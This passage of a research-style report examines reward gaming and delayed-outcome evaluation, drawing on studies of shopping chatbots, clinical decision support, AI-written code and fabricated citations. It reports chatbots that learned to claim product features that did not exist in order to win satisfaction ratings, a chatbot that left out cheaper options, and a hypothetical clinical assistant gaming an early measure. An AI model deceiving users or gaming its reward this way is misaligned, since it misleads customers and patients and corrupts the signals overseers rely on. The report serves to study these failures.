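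The best evidence supports checking facts instead of impressions. Wen and colleagues greatly reduced the misleading effect by training on true answers, and Chandna and colleagues got most of their gain in accuracy by giving the models the full story. Both results concern the reward, not a panel that judges a finished model, but the reasoning carries over, because a rater who looks up each quotation in the story no longer relies on how convincing it sounds. Such checks are slow, so *JuryProbe* (2026) uses them selectively. It plants false claims to find where a panel of judges tends to miss the same errors, then checks the panel's riskiest approvals against evidence.

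Seeded items, which are planted items with known answers, are also the most direct way to measure the mistakes that human raters share. Suppose the developer in the earlier example slips 200 outputs that it knows to be gamed into the two raters' work, and both raters miss 24 of them, or 12%. If their mistakes were independent, both would have missed only about two, so their mistakes are not independent. At least one rater flagged 88 of the 1,000 ordinary outputs. These should be 88% of all the gamed ones, so the estimated total is 88/0.88 = 100. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 12%, the total is between about 95 and 105.

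Small sets of known items give much rougher estimates. Wen and colleagues had each recruit judge ten items before the study and dropped those who did badly or seemed to cheat, leaving 35 of 45 freelancers and 10 of 20 students. Those who remained still accepted 48% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers. A rater who is right only 60% of the time will get at least eight of ten items right about one time in six. Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100 trusted examples to study a panel of LLM judges. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on only about five of those 100 examples.

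A larger problem is that seeded mistakes must be as hard to spot as the model's real ones. On the same story questions, the raters accepted 41% of wrong answers from the model before training and 65% from the model trained on judgements of arguments. A developer who seeded the panel's work with the earlier model's mistakes would have badly underestimated how many of the later model's mistakes the panel accepted. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that LLM judges' error rates can also depend on the transcripts they read, so rates measured on one agent don't generally hold for another.

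Automatic detectors can fail in a similar way. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF. This is evidence against the detector transfer prediction, at least for detectors tested only on planted misbehaviour.

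A developer can reduce the mismatch by taking seeded items from the released model itself. It would run the model on questions with known answers and mix the wrong outputs into the panel's work. It would have to repeat this after each update, because training may change how convincing the wrong answers are. The method works only for questions whose answers somebody can establish. A panel's miss rate on programs with thorough tests may be a poor guide to its miss rate on business advice, where a fault may become clear only months later.

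## Feedback given before and after the outcome is known

The raters who accepted wrong answers in the experiments by Wen and colleagues never learned the right ones. Users of a released model sometimes find out whether its advice was good, for example when the television they bought on its advice arrives or when they take the exam it helped them prepare for. A developer could wait until then to ask for a rating, and train on that rating instead of an earlier one.

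### A shopping assistant and two rewards

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), compared the two kinds of rating on chatbots that advise shoppers. In each scenario a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. The chatbot has a table with the price and eight features of each product, though some features are listed as "not specified". The customer cannot see the features, so has to ask the chatbot about them before buying one of the products or nothing.

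Because the researchers wrote the tables, they could score every decision exactly. The score, which they call true utility, is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product does not meet the requirement. Otherwise it is

$$U = \frac{\text{lowest price among the products that meet the requirement}}{\text{price paid}}$$

If two of the televisions have 8K resolution and cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. This utility score is the gold reward.

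The proxy reward came from comparisons between two shops. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model much larger than the chatbots, played the customer, talked to both shops' chatbots and stated which shop's service it preferred. Under immediate feedback, it stated its preference just after the shopping decision. Under hindsight feedback, it first learned how the purchase had turned out, for example whether the television had 8K resolution. A language model also supplied the outcome, so no real shopper or delivery was involved.

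The researchers trained chatbots on each kind of feedback, using 10,000 comparisons for the shopping task. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
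| Direct preference optimisation | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product that did not meet their requirement, because no other result scores below zero. Those customers' satisfaction was near the top of the scale. Satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell, so the predicted divergence occurred in this testbed. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked or that the table did not list. In one conversation it recommended the cheapest television and said it had 8K resolution, although the table gave no resolution for it.

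The damage also spread beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on question answering in HaluEval, a benchmark for spotting invented facts. Its accuracy was 57% before this training, 50% after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and 58% after training on hindsight feedback.

### Why a simulated outcome can help

A customer who rates a chatbot immediately is in effect rating a forecast. Suppose the sales talk makes a customer 90% sure that a television has 8K resolution and is the cheapest that does. The customer expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A more persuasive chatbot can raise that figure without changing the television. If the television lacks the feature, the outcome is −1 whatever the chatbot claimed. Liang and colleagues write the two values as averages of the same utility over different beliefs about the state of the world $s$:

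$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{customer's belief}}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{simulator's belief}}[U(s)]$$

The chatbot's words can change what the customer believes, but they cannot affect a simulator that does not read the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that even a crude simulator is therefore useful. They tested this by having the small chatbot model simulate the outcomes itself, which gave a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

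A chatbot trained with a simulator can still learn the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly gave every expensive television 8K resolution, the chatbot would learn to recommend expensive televisions. Using one large model as customer, judge and simulator also makes shared errors more likely. The researchers checked the model against people in ten scenarios with 30 participants each. Its preference between the two shops matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's with 95% accuracy. The ten matches are reassuring, but by the reasoning used earlier for audits, they are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%.

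How long the evaluator should wait depends on how long the consequences last. Liang and colleagues show that after $N$ steps the observed difference in utility between two assistants is within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true difference. Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst results possible at a single step, and $\gamma$ sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and results run from 0 to 1, the possible error is 9 with no waiting, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, so that distant consequences matter almost as much as near ones, reaching the same 0.05 takes about 750 steps. A missing feature on a television shows up on the first day. Bad career advice might need the longer wait.

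### Two hundred people rate the service twice

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each one a shopping scenario with a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Half got the version trained on immediate feedback and half the version trained on hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature and the price, and the chatbot gave prewritten replies. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose to keep the product or return it.

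| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first ratings, the worse chatbot scored 0.05 higher, with a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference was too small to distinguish the chatbots. In the second ratings, they differed by 1.06, more than five standard errors.

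First ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. Early ratings may therefore measure an honest assistant reasonably well but become useless once a developer trains on them. A company could run into this problem if it validates satisfaction scores on one model and then uses them to train the next.

The participants had no money at stake, the task took about five minutes, and they learned the outcome almost at once. The study also left out the original Llama-3-8B, so it shows only that people did worse with one trained chatbot than with the other. The evidence that immediate feedback made a chatbot worse during training comes from the simulated customers.

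Hindsight feedback also left one kind of failure uncorrected. In one scenario, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at \$950 and \$770. The chatbot trained on hindsight described only the \$950 machine and called it the only one that qualified. The customer bought it and had no cause for complaint, since it did have adjustable racks. The utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer had no way of knowing that it was less than 1. Liang and colleagues attribute this to partial hindsight, in which the evaluator sees how the chosen product turned out but not the others. When they gave the evaluator full information, satisfaction and utility rose together, but real customers seldom have that information.

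### Good practice scores, worse exams

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics. Nobody trained a reward on the students' ratings or marks, so the trial is not evidence about gaming, but it shows that an assistant's apparent usefulness early on can differ greatly from its effect on later results.

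The trial ran in the autumn of 2023, with four 90-minute sessions for each of about fifty classes. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam in which each problem closely resembled one from the practice. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group used textbooks and notes. The second also had GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4 with an instruction to help solve the problem. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with instructions that included teachers' solutions, common mistakes and a direction to give hints instead of answers.

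| Average score out of 100, after adjustment | Textbooks | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice and 17% lower in the exam, though the uncertainty in the exam estimate allows for a loss of anywhere from about 3% to 30%. The simpler comparison that Bastani and colleagues preregistered shows a smaller loss of about 11%, which is also statistically significant. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice. Their exam scores were statistically indistinguishable from the textbook group's, though the data also fit a loss or gain of several per cent.

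The likely reason is that students copied the answers without learning the methods behind them, right or wrong. The researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common request, which was to be told the answer, ten times for each of 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled the students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems resembling those it got wrong through faulty reasoning. The researchers found no such effect.

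After each exam, the students estimated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those who had used GPT Base did worse than the textbook group but did not report doing worse. They estimated that they had learned slightly less, so some may have noticed part of the loss, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than the textbook group, when they had done about the same. A company that surveyed these students would have found no clear sign of harm from GPT Base and an apparent benefit from GPT Tutor.

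"Later" here means later in the same 90-minute session. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that long-term learning needs much more research. The trial also covered only one subject in one school, when chatbots were new.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) agrees with the school trial, as its title indicates. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 210 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools, then tested them without help immediately and again a week later. The second test can show whether an early gain or loss lasts, which an exam in the same session cannot.

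### When the second signal corrects the first

Both groups had experienced the outcome, but only the shoppers corrected their ratings, because they could check the advice themselves. A buyer who was promised 8K resolution and received something else knows that the advice was bad. A student who scores 27 in an exam cannot tell that the score would have been 32 after practising with a textbook, and it took a control group to find that out. Later ratings are therefore good at exposing false claims about things users can inspect, but they are a poor measure of how much difference the assistant made, because users don't see what would have happened without it.

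People who rate an assistant after the outcome is known may credit the wrong cause. A student may blame a low mark on a hard exam, and a patient may thank a chatbot for a cold that would have passed anyway. If most people credit good results to the assistant and bad ones to circumstances, the later ratings will be too favourable.

Some users never learn the outcome, such as the dishwasher buyer and people who buy nothing. In the human study, non-buyers received no further information before their second rating. If a chatbot falsely claims that no television in the shop has 8K resolution, a customer who leaves without buying sees nothing to contradict it. If the developer trains only on outcomes that customers see, the chatbot can avoid bad later ratings by being accurate, but also by discouraging purchases or leaving out options.

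People may also rate an option more highly after choosing it, a tendency psychologists have long described. Liang and colleagues' participants readily lowered their ratings, but they had spent nothing and could return the product with a click. Someone who had paid \$1,438 for the television and recommended it to friends would have more reason to defend the choice, and neither study tested how much that affects ratings.

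These losses multiply. Suppose a false claim raises a customer's rating by 0.5 points, but the rating later falls by 2 points if the customer discovers the truth, blames the chatbot and revises it. The claim lowers the average rating only if this happens in more than a quarter of cases. If 80% of customers discover the truth, half of those blame the chatbot and 60% of those revise their rating, the share is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24%, so training on the later rating would still slightly reward the false claim. If 80% of those who blame the chatbot revised their rating, the share would be 32% and training would discourage the claim.

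### Learning from delayed results

Two projects from 2026 train models on delayed consequences without relying on users' ratings. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) presents SMB Bench, in which an agent runs a business from its records. To train Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, the researchers restore a business to its state on a particular morning and run four continuations from there. All four share the same history and the same future random events, so any difference in earnings comes from the agent's decisions. The students lacked this comparison, which is possible here only because the future is simulated.

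Agents can misread sales records. When a shop runs out of an item, its sales fall to zero, which looks like a lack of demand. Adding formulas that correct for this, along with advice on wholesalers, to the agent's instructions raised its return by \$959, with a margin of \$332.

*LARC* (2026) trains models on real results from automated jobs in two public software projects, NumPy and pandas. The models make predictions about each job when it starts, and its recorded result becomes training data when it finishes. If one job starts at the same moment as another finishes, the model makes its prediction before training on the new result, so no result leaks into a prediction. The study replays past records, so the predictions do not affect the jobs. An assistant's advice, by contrast, changes what its users do and therefore which outcomes get recorded.

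*LARC* also warns that an update can use evidence from a narrow or delayed part of the work to change predictions about a different part. If short jobs finish first, for example, the model will learn from them and apply the lesson to long jobs that are still running. An assistant that learned from its users' outcomes would have the same difficulty, because users would discover a wrong train time within hours but might not discover a poor choice of pension for decades.

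## Following patients and merged code for weeks and months

The experiments with shoppers and students lasted minutes or hours. Researchers have followed the effects of released AI systems for longer in clinics and in software projects, where ordinary records show some of the later outcomes.

### An assistant that checks clinical notes

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship treat most patients. In January 2025 it gave a random half of the officers in each clinic a tool called AI Consult. Whenever an officer finishes a section of a patient's record, the tool sends the notes to GPT-4o to check for mistakes. It then shows a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for a moderate concern or a red pop-up for a serious one. Officers must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

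*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,589 visits to officers with the tool and 18,990 to officers without it. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know that the study concerned an AI tool, rated the notes from a random 5,666 visits. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. After a month to get used to the tool, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

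The physicians often disagreed with one another. Pairs of them rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If they misjudged visits equally often in both groups, this noise made the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

The effect may have looked larger than it was because the physicians saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. An officer who asked about a symptom without writing it down would look careless, so a reminder from the tool could improve the record without changing the care. Language models also rated the notes, and GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law, the idea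 that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, may explain the difference. Officers had revised their notes while one language model checked them, so another may have rated the revised notes too favorably.

Penda also turned one of the tool's outputs into a target for its staff by tracking the share of visits that ended with a red alert and telling officers how they ranked against their colleagues. Among officers with the tool, the share fell from 35–40% to 20%. An officer can clear a red alert by changing the treatment or by changing the note. The alerts tracked quality in most areas. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment and 34% of those that ended in green. For the choice of medical tests, however, the error rates were 29% and 31%, so clearing those alerts may have achieved little.

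### Patients a week later

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. Among those who answered, 4.3% of patients seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they were not feeling better. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. The formula used earlier to compare two rates of gaming gives the number of answers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference:

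$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.043 \times 0.957 + 0.038 \times 0.962]}{(0.043-0.038)^2} \approx 24{,}400$$

The study had 7,331 answers in one group and 7,918 in the other. If the tool reduces the share of unwell patients by half a percentage point, a study of this size would detect the reduction only about 35% of the time.

Only 38.5% of patients answered the call, so 24,400 answers would take about 63,000 visits per group. Patients also cluster by officer. If this raised the required number by half, as a later trial assumed in its planning, each group would need about 95,000 visits. Penda records about 400,000 visits a year, and a little under half of the visits during the study were eligible and had the patient's consent. The two groups together would therefore need about a year of such visits.

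The missing answers could also bias the result. Although nearly equal shares of the two groups answered, the people who answered may have differed between the groups. Suppose the tool made no difference and 43 of every 1,000 patients in both groups were still unwell. Without the tool, unwell patients answer as often as everybody else, so the survey gives the correct figure of 4.3%. With the tool, only 34% of unwell patients answer, perhaps because more of them have gone to another clinic. The survey then gives 3.8%, although the overall response rate falls only from 38.5% to 38.3%. This small difference in who answers would account for the whole observed effect.

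Patients' behaviour can be a poor guide to the quality of their care, even when everyone answers follow-up questions. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients whose officer had prescribed inappropriate drugs went elsewhere for treatment after the visit, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients may have felt that a prescription met their needs whether or not they needed it. If so, an assistant that talks officers out of prescribing unnecessary antibiotics could do worse on this measure because it gives better advice. The researchers ran this comparison after seeing the data, and the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

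### A trial that reached almost everyone

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the tool in the same network between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in phoned on days 3 and 14, and called again daily if nobody answered. The trial lost only 90 patients to follow-up, 61 from the group with the tool and 29 from the other, partly because it excluded people who were unwilling to take follow-up calls.

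The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered patients who came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Pairs of family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The clinics probably explain much of the reversal, because they contributed very unequally to the two groups. One supplied 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, and another supplied 401 without it and 1,088 with it. If one clinic sees sicker patients than another, the raw rates partly reflect that difference,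 so other causes can outweigh a small effect even in a randomised trial.

The planners sized the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The adjusted results suggest about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 16,200 patients per group, after the same allowance for patients who share an officer, but the trial analysed only about 4,700 per group. In simulations for the trial, detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions required more than 100,000 patients.

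The notes improved again. A panel of physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. Both studies found better notes, but neither detected an improvement in patients' health. The tool may have mainly improved record-keeping, or it may have improved care in ways that seldom matter within two weeks, since about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without it. Neither study was large enough to distinguish between these explanations.

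OpenAI had not trained GPT-4o on Penda's alerts or the physicians' ratings, so neither study tests for reward gaming, but both show how much follow-up such a test would need. To confirm the divergence prediction in clinics, a developer would have to compare patients' outcomes under two versions of a model, one trained further on the proxy reward than the other, and detect a difference that may be as small as the ones in these studies.

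### More code and no more reverts

Researchers can learn what became of a code change without contacting anyone, because the system that stores the code records every later edit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such records to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

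Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly as a share of pull requests.

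This revert rate is the share of pull requests that are themselves reverts. It falls when a team speeds up, even if the share of changes that are later reverted stays the same. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in one month and 2,000 in the next, and always reverts 1% of its changes a month later. In the second month it makes 10 reverts among 2,000 changes, a rate of 0.5%, which is half the true rate. The effect at this company was probably smaller because its output grew over many months. He and colleagues acknowledge this dilution. They also found that AI-labelled pull requests were about six percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, but this doesn't measure how often people undid AI-written changes.

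A correctly measured revert rate would still be weak evidence of quality. A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to the change that caused it, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose developers notice half of all faults during a study, trace 60% of those, and undo 20% of the changes they trace. A hundred faulty changes then produce

$$100 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 = 6 \text{ reverts}$$

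If the number of faulty changes doubles from 12 to 24 while the share developers notice falls from half to a quarter, there are still six reverts. Developers could plausibly notice a smaller share when they read less of the code, and gaming makes the faults even harder to notice.

Other figures from the company are ambiguous. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is a rough test because He and colleagues had no data on which files each change touched. They interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out lasting harm. Auditing a random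 sample of merged changes, much as METR's maintainers reviewed patches before merging, would be a more direct way to find faults.

### Following individual lines

Researchers can also track each line of code until somebody edits or deletes it. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) did this in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Lines merged in May 2026 had only days to change, so the researchers used survival analysis, which counts each line only for the time they could observe it.

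Overall, agents' lines and people's lines changed at similar rates. But agents' lines had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, and agents introduced more security weaknesses. A count of all edits would have missed this difference, because developers also rewrite good code when they extend it and leave bad code alone when nobody uses it. Agents' code needed more upkeep in projects that merged more changes without review, about 6% more for each additional 10 percentage points in the share of unreviewed merges. This raises concern about the company that He and colleagues studied, although its automated reviews may have replaced some of the lost checking.

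Other studies of code survival have conflicting results. *Will It Survive?* (2026) compared agents' and people's code within 215 projects and found that agents' code was not modified sooner. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, cite one study in which human lines lasted longer than those of every agent it covered. To see how much such findings depend on method, they analysed 854,139 lines in 88 ways, varying, for example, how they tracked a line and whether they compared code within projects or across them.

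For agents that a person supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, the analysis choices changed the size of the effect but rarely its direction, and the agents' code tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the method. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, it did so in only three, no more than they found after shuffling the labels at random.

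Rahman and colleagues also found that the result on corrective changes depends on how researchers identify corrections. On their data, keyword rules had an agreement of only 0.38 with human labels, while language models reached about 0.7. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases. They measured an agreement of 0.94, but on only 100 changes, which one of them had labelled. Their finding is plausible but needs to be replicated with better labels. Even if confirmed, it would show only that agents' code had more faults, not that a reward encouraged those faults.

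Studies of code also have a form of loss to follow-up. If software tracks a line only by its position in a file, a line that a developer moves can look deleted. Xia and Miller identified agents by names and signatures in the project's records, so they counted agent code as human if a developer submitted it without a signature. That mistake makes agent and human code look more alike than they are.

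### Results for a model that has been replaced

Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patient in July 2025, and the trial appeared on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The tool ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers call their result a "temporal benchmark" because newer versions are likely to reason better. In its post on the first Penda study, OpenAI had already reported that its models' performance on HealthBench, a test of health advice, doubled between GPT-4o and o3. The design seems safe based on the trial, but a clinic choosing a model in 2026 could not tell from it how a newer model would perform.

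The code studies have the opposite problem, because their long windows mix several models. Three new Claude models came out while He and colleagues were following the company, and the researchers could not separate the models' effects from the steady rise in use. *Will It Survive?* found that its results depended partly on when the code was merged. A developer who waits a year for outcomes may get a precise average over models that nobody uses any more, with no estimate for any single model.

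### Predicting a late result from early ones

In 2019 the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a way to shorten the wait, called the surrogate index. It combines several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome. Researchers first take past records that contain both the early measures $S$ and the late outcome $Y$, and estimate the average outcome for each combination of early results:

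$$\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s\,]$$

They then run a new experiment only long enough to collect the early measures, calculate $\mu$ for every participant, and compare the averages of the two groups:

$$\text{predicted effect} = \overline{\mu(S)}_{\text{treated}} - \overline{\mu(S)}_{\text{untreated}}$$

An invented clinic records one early measure, whether patients feel better on day 3. In past records, 1% of those who felt better and 5% of those who did not went to hospital within six months. In a new experiment, 70% of patients feel better on day 3 without an assistant and 80% with one. The predicted hospital rates are $0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 5\% = 2.2\%$ without the assistant and $0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 1.8\%$ with it. Detecting that difference directly would take about 19,200 patients per group and six months, while detecting the difference on day 3 would take about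 290 per group and three days. Uncertainty in the past records would add some error to the prediction.

Early measures can stand in for a delayed outcome only if they capture everything the treatment does to that outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states this assumption as a requirement that, once a patient's early measures and background are known, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve the prediction of the outcome. The relation between early measures and outcome must also be the same in the past records and the new experiment. Including more early measures makes the assumption easier to defend, but a hidden cause of both early and late results can still violate it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes one possible result, the surrogate paradox, in which a change increases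 users' short-term engagement but fewer of them stay in the long run.

The index can work well when the assumption holds. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's predictions with revenue over the following 18 months. After the first month, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy, so how the early results are combined can matter a lot.

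### Why training breaks the prediction

Suppose the clinic's developer now trains the assistant to raise the share of patients who feel better on day 3. The assistant learns to recommend strong painkillers more often, and another 10% of patients say they feel better. The painkillers hide these patients' symptoms without treating the illness, so their risk of going to hospital stays at 5%.

| | No assistant | Assistant before training | Assistant after training |
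|---|---|---|---|
| Feel better on day 3 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Predicted hospital rate | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Actual hospital rate | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The index predicts an improvement that never happens. Among patients who say they feel better, the risk is now $(80 \times 1\% + 10 \times 5\%)/90$, or about 1.4%, up from 1% in past records. Knowing that the trained assistant advised a patient therefore adds information about the outcome beyond the patient's own report, which the assumption rules out. If the painkillers also delayed treatment, the actual rate would rise while the prediction fell.

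Training reinforces any behavior that raises the early measure, including behavior that was rare or absent in the past records. Penda's data suggest that recommending more drugs could be one example. A model rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere for care could learn to do this if patients given unnecessary drugs are less likely to leave.

Choosing between finished models by their early results has the same effect, but weaker, as when OpenAI chose HH. When companies run experiments, they often judge whether a change has succeeded by a single score built from such early measures, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026).

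Developers can keep some early measures out of both training and selection and build the index only from those. This helps as long as gaming the rewarded measures does not also change the excluded ones. For the clinic, a blood test on day 3 would be safer than a second question about how the patient feels, because painkillers would change the answers to both questions. The developer can check the index against hospital records when they arrive. But a good match for one model does not carry over to the next if retraining produces a new way to raise the early measures. Each retrained model therefore needs its own check against late outcomes, which brings back the wait that the index was meant to avoid.

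## Invented citations: gaming or ordinary error?

Later outcomes can show that an answer was wrong, but they seldom show why the model gave it. A language model that cites a nonexistent court case may have failed to remember a real one, which is an ordinary error. It may also have learned in training that raters who do not look up references give higher scores to answers that include them, which would be reward gaming. Better search or a larger model might fix a memory failure, but a habit learned from the reward is likely to return until the developer changes the reward.

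Naboulsi (2026) tested the gaming explanation in a preregistered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Naboulsi published the hypotheses and planned analysis before questioning any model.

### Nine hundred questions, twelve models

The 900 questions are split equally among US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions have well-known sources, a third have real but rarely cited sources, and a third ask about made-up works. Naboulsi searched several databases for titles similar to the made-up ones to make sure none of them was real.

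The main argument depends on the obscure sources. A model with a poor memory can recall neither an obscure reference nor a non-existent one, so memory failures should look much the same on both. Naboulsi expected gaming to grow fastest on the obscure sources, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest.

The models came from three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Their developer had released a version of each after every stage of training. Each base model, which only predicts text, went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then direct preference optimisation. The final Tülu versions also went through reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

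Each model answered every question under four prompts. The first contained only the question, and the second also asked for at least two academic citations. The third said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth asked for a long answer and did not mention sources. The models produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations.

### Checking the citations

A program looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases. It confirmed 21.7% as real, labeled 42.9% fabricated and left the rest unresolved. Naboulsi checked a sample of 50 by hand and found that the program was right only 46% of the time, because it could not distinguish works that do not exist from works missing from its databases.

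Naboulsi therefore passed the 31,980 unconfirmed citations to an LLM judge with web search, which raised agreement on the sample to 96%. But 88% of the citations in that sample were real, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 88%. In a second sample of 150, which contained more fabrications, the judge caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated.

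The second sample also showed that only 12 of 20 citations the program had confirmed as real were genuine. Naboulsi therefore had the judge recheck 6,852 confirmed citations and reported every main result with and without this correction. The corrected figures appear below.

The judge's standards also drifted. It classified 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and about half of the later ones, although the mix of questions had hardly changed. Naboulsi found no sign that the drift differed between training stages, so comparisons between stages are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. All the human labels came from Naboulsi.

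### Which predictions failed

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Post-training raises invention fastest where the source is real but obscure | Failed |
| Asking for citations raises invention more in post-trained models than in base models | Supported |
| Closed commercial models also respond to the request | Not tested, because the study included none |
| A probe can detect invented citations from the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter model | Not tested at that size, with mixed results on the 8-billion-parameter model |
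| A judge that sees only surface features of citations prefers post-trained answers in over 60% of pairs | Supported, at 86% |

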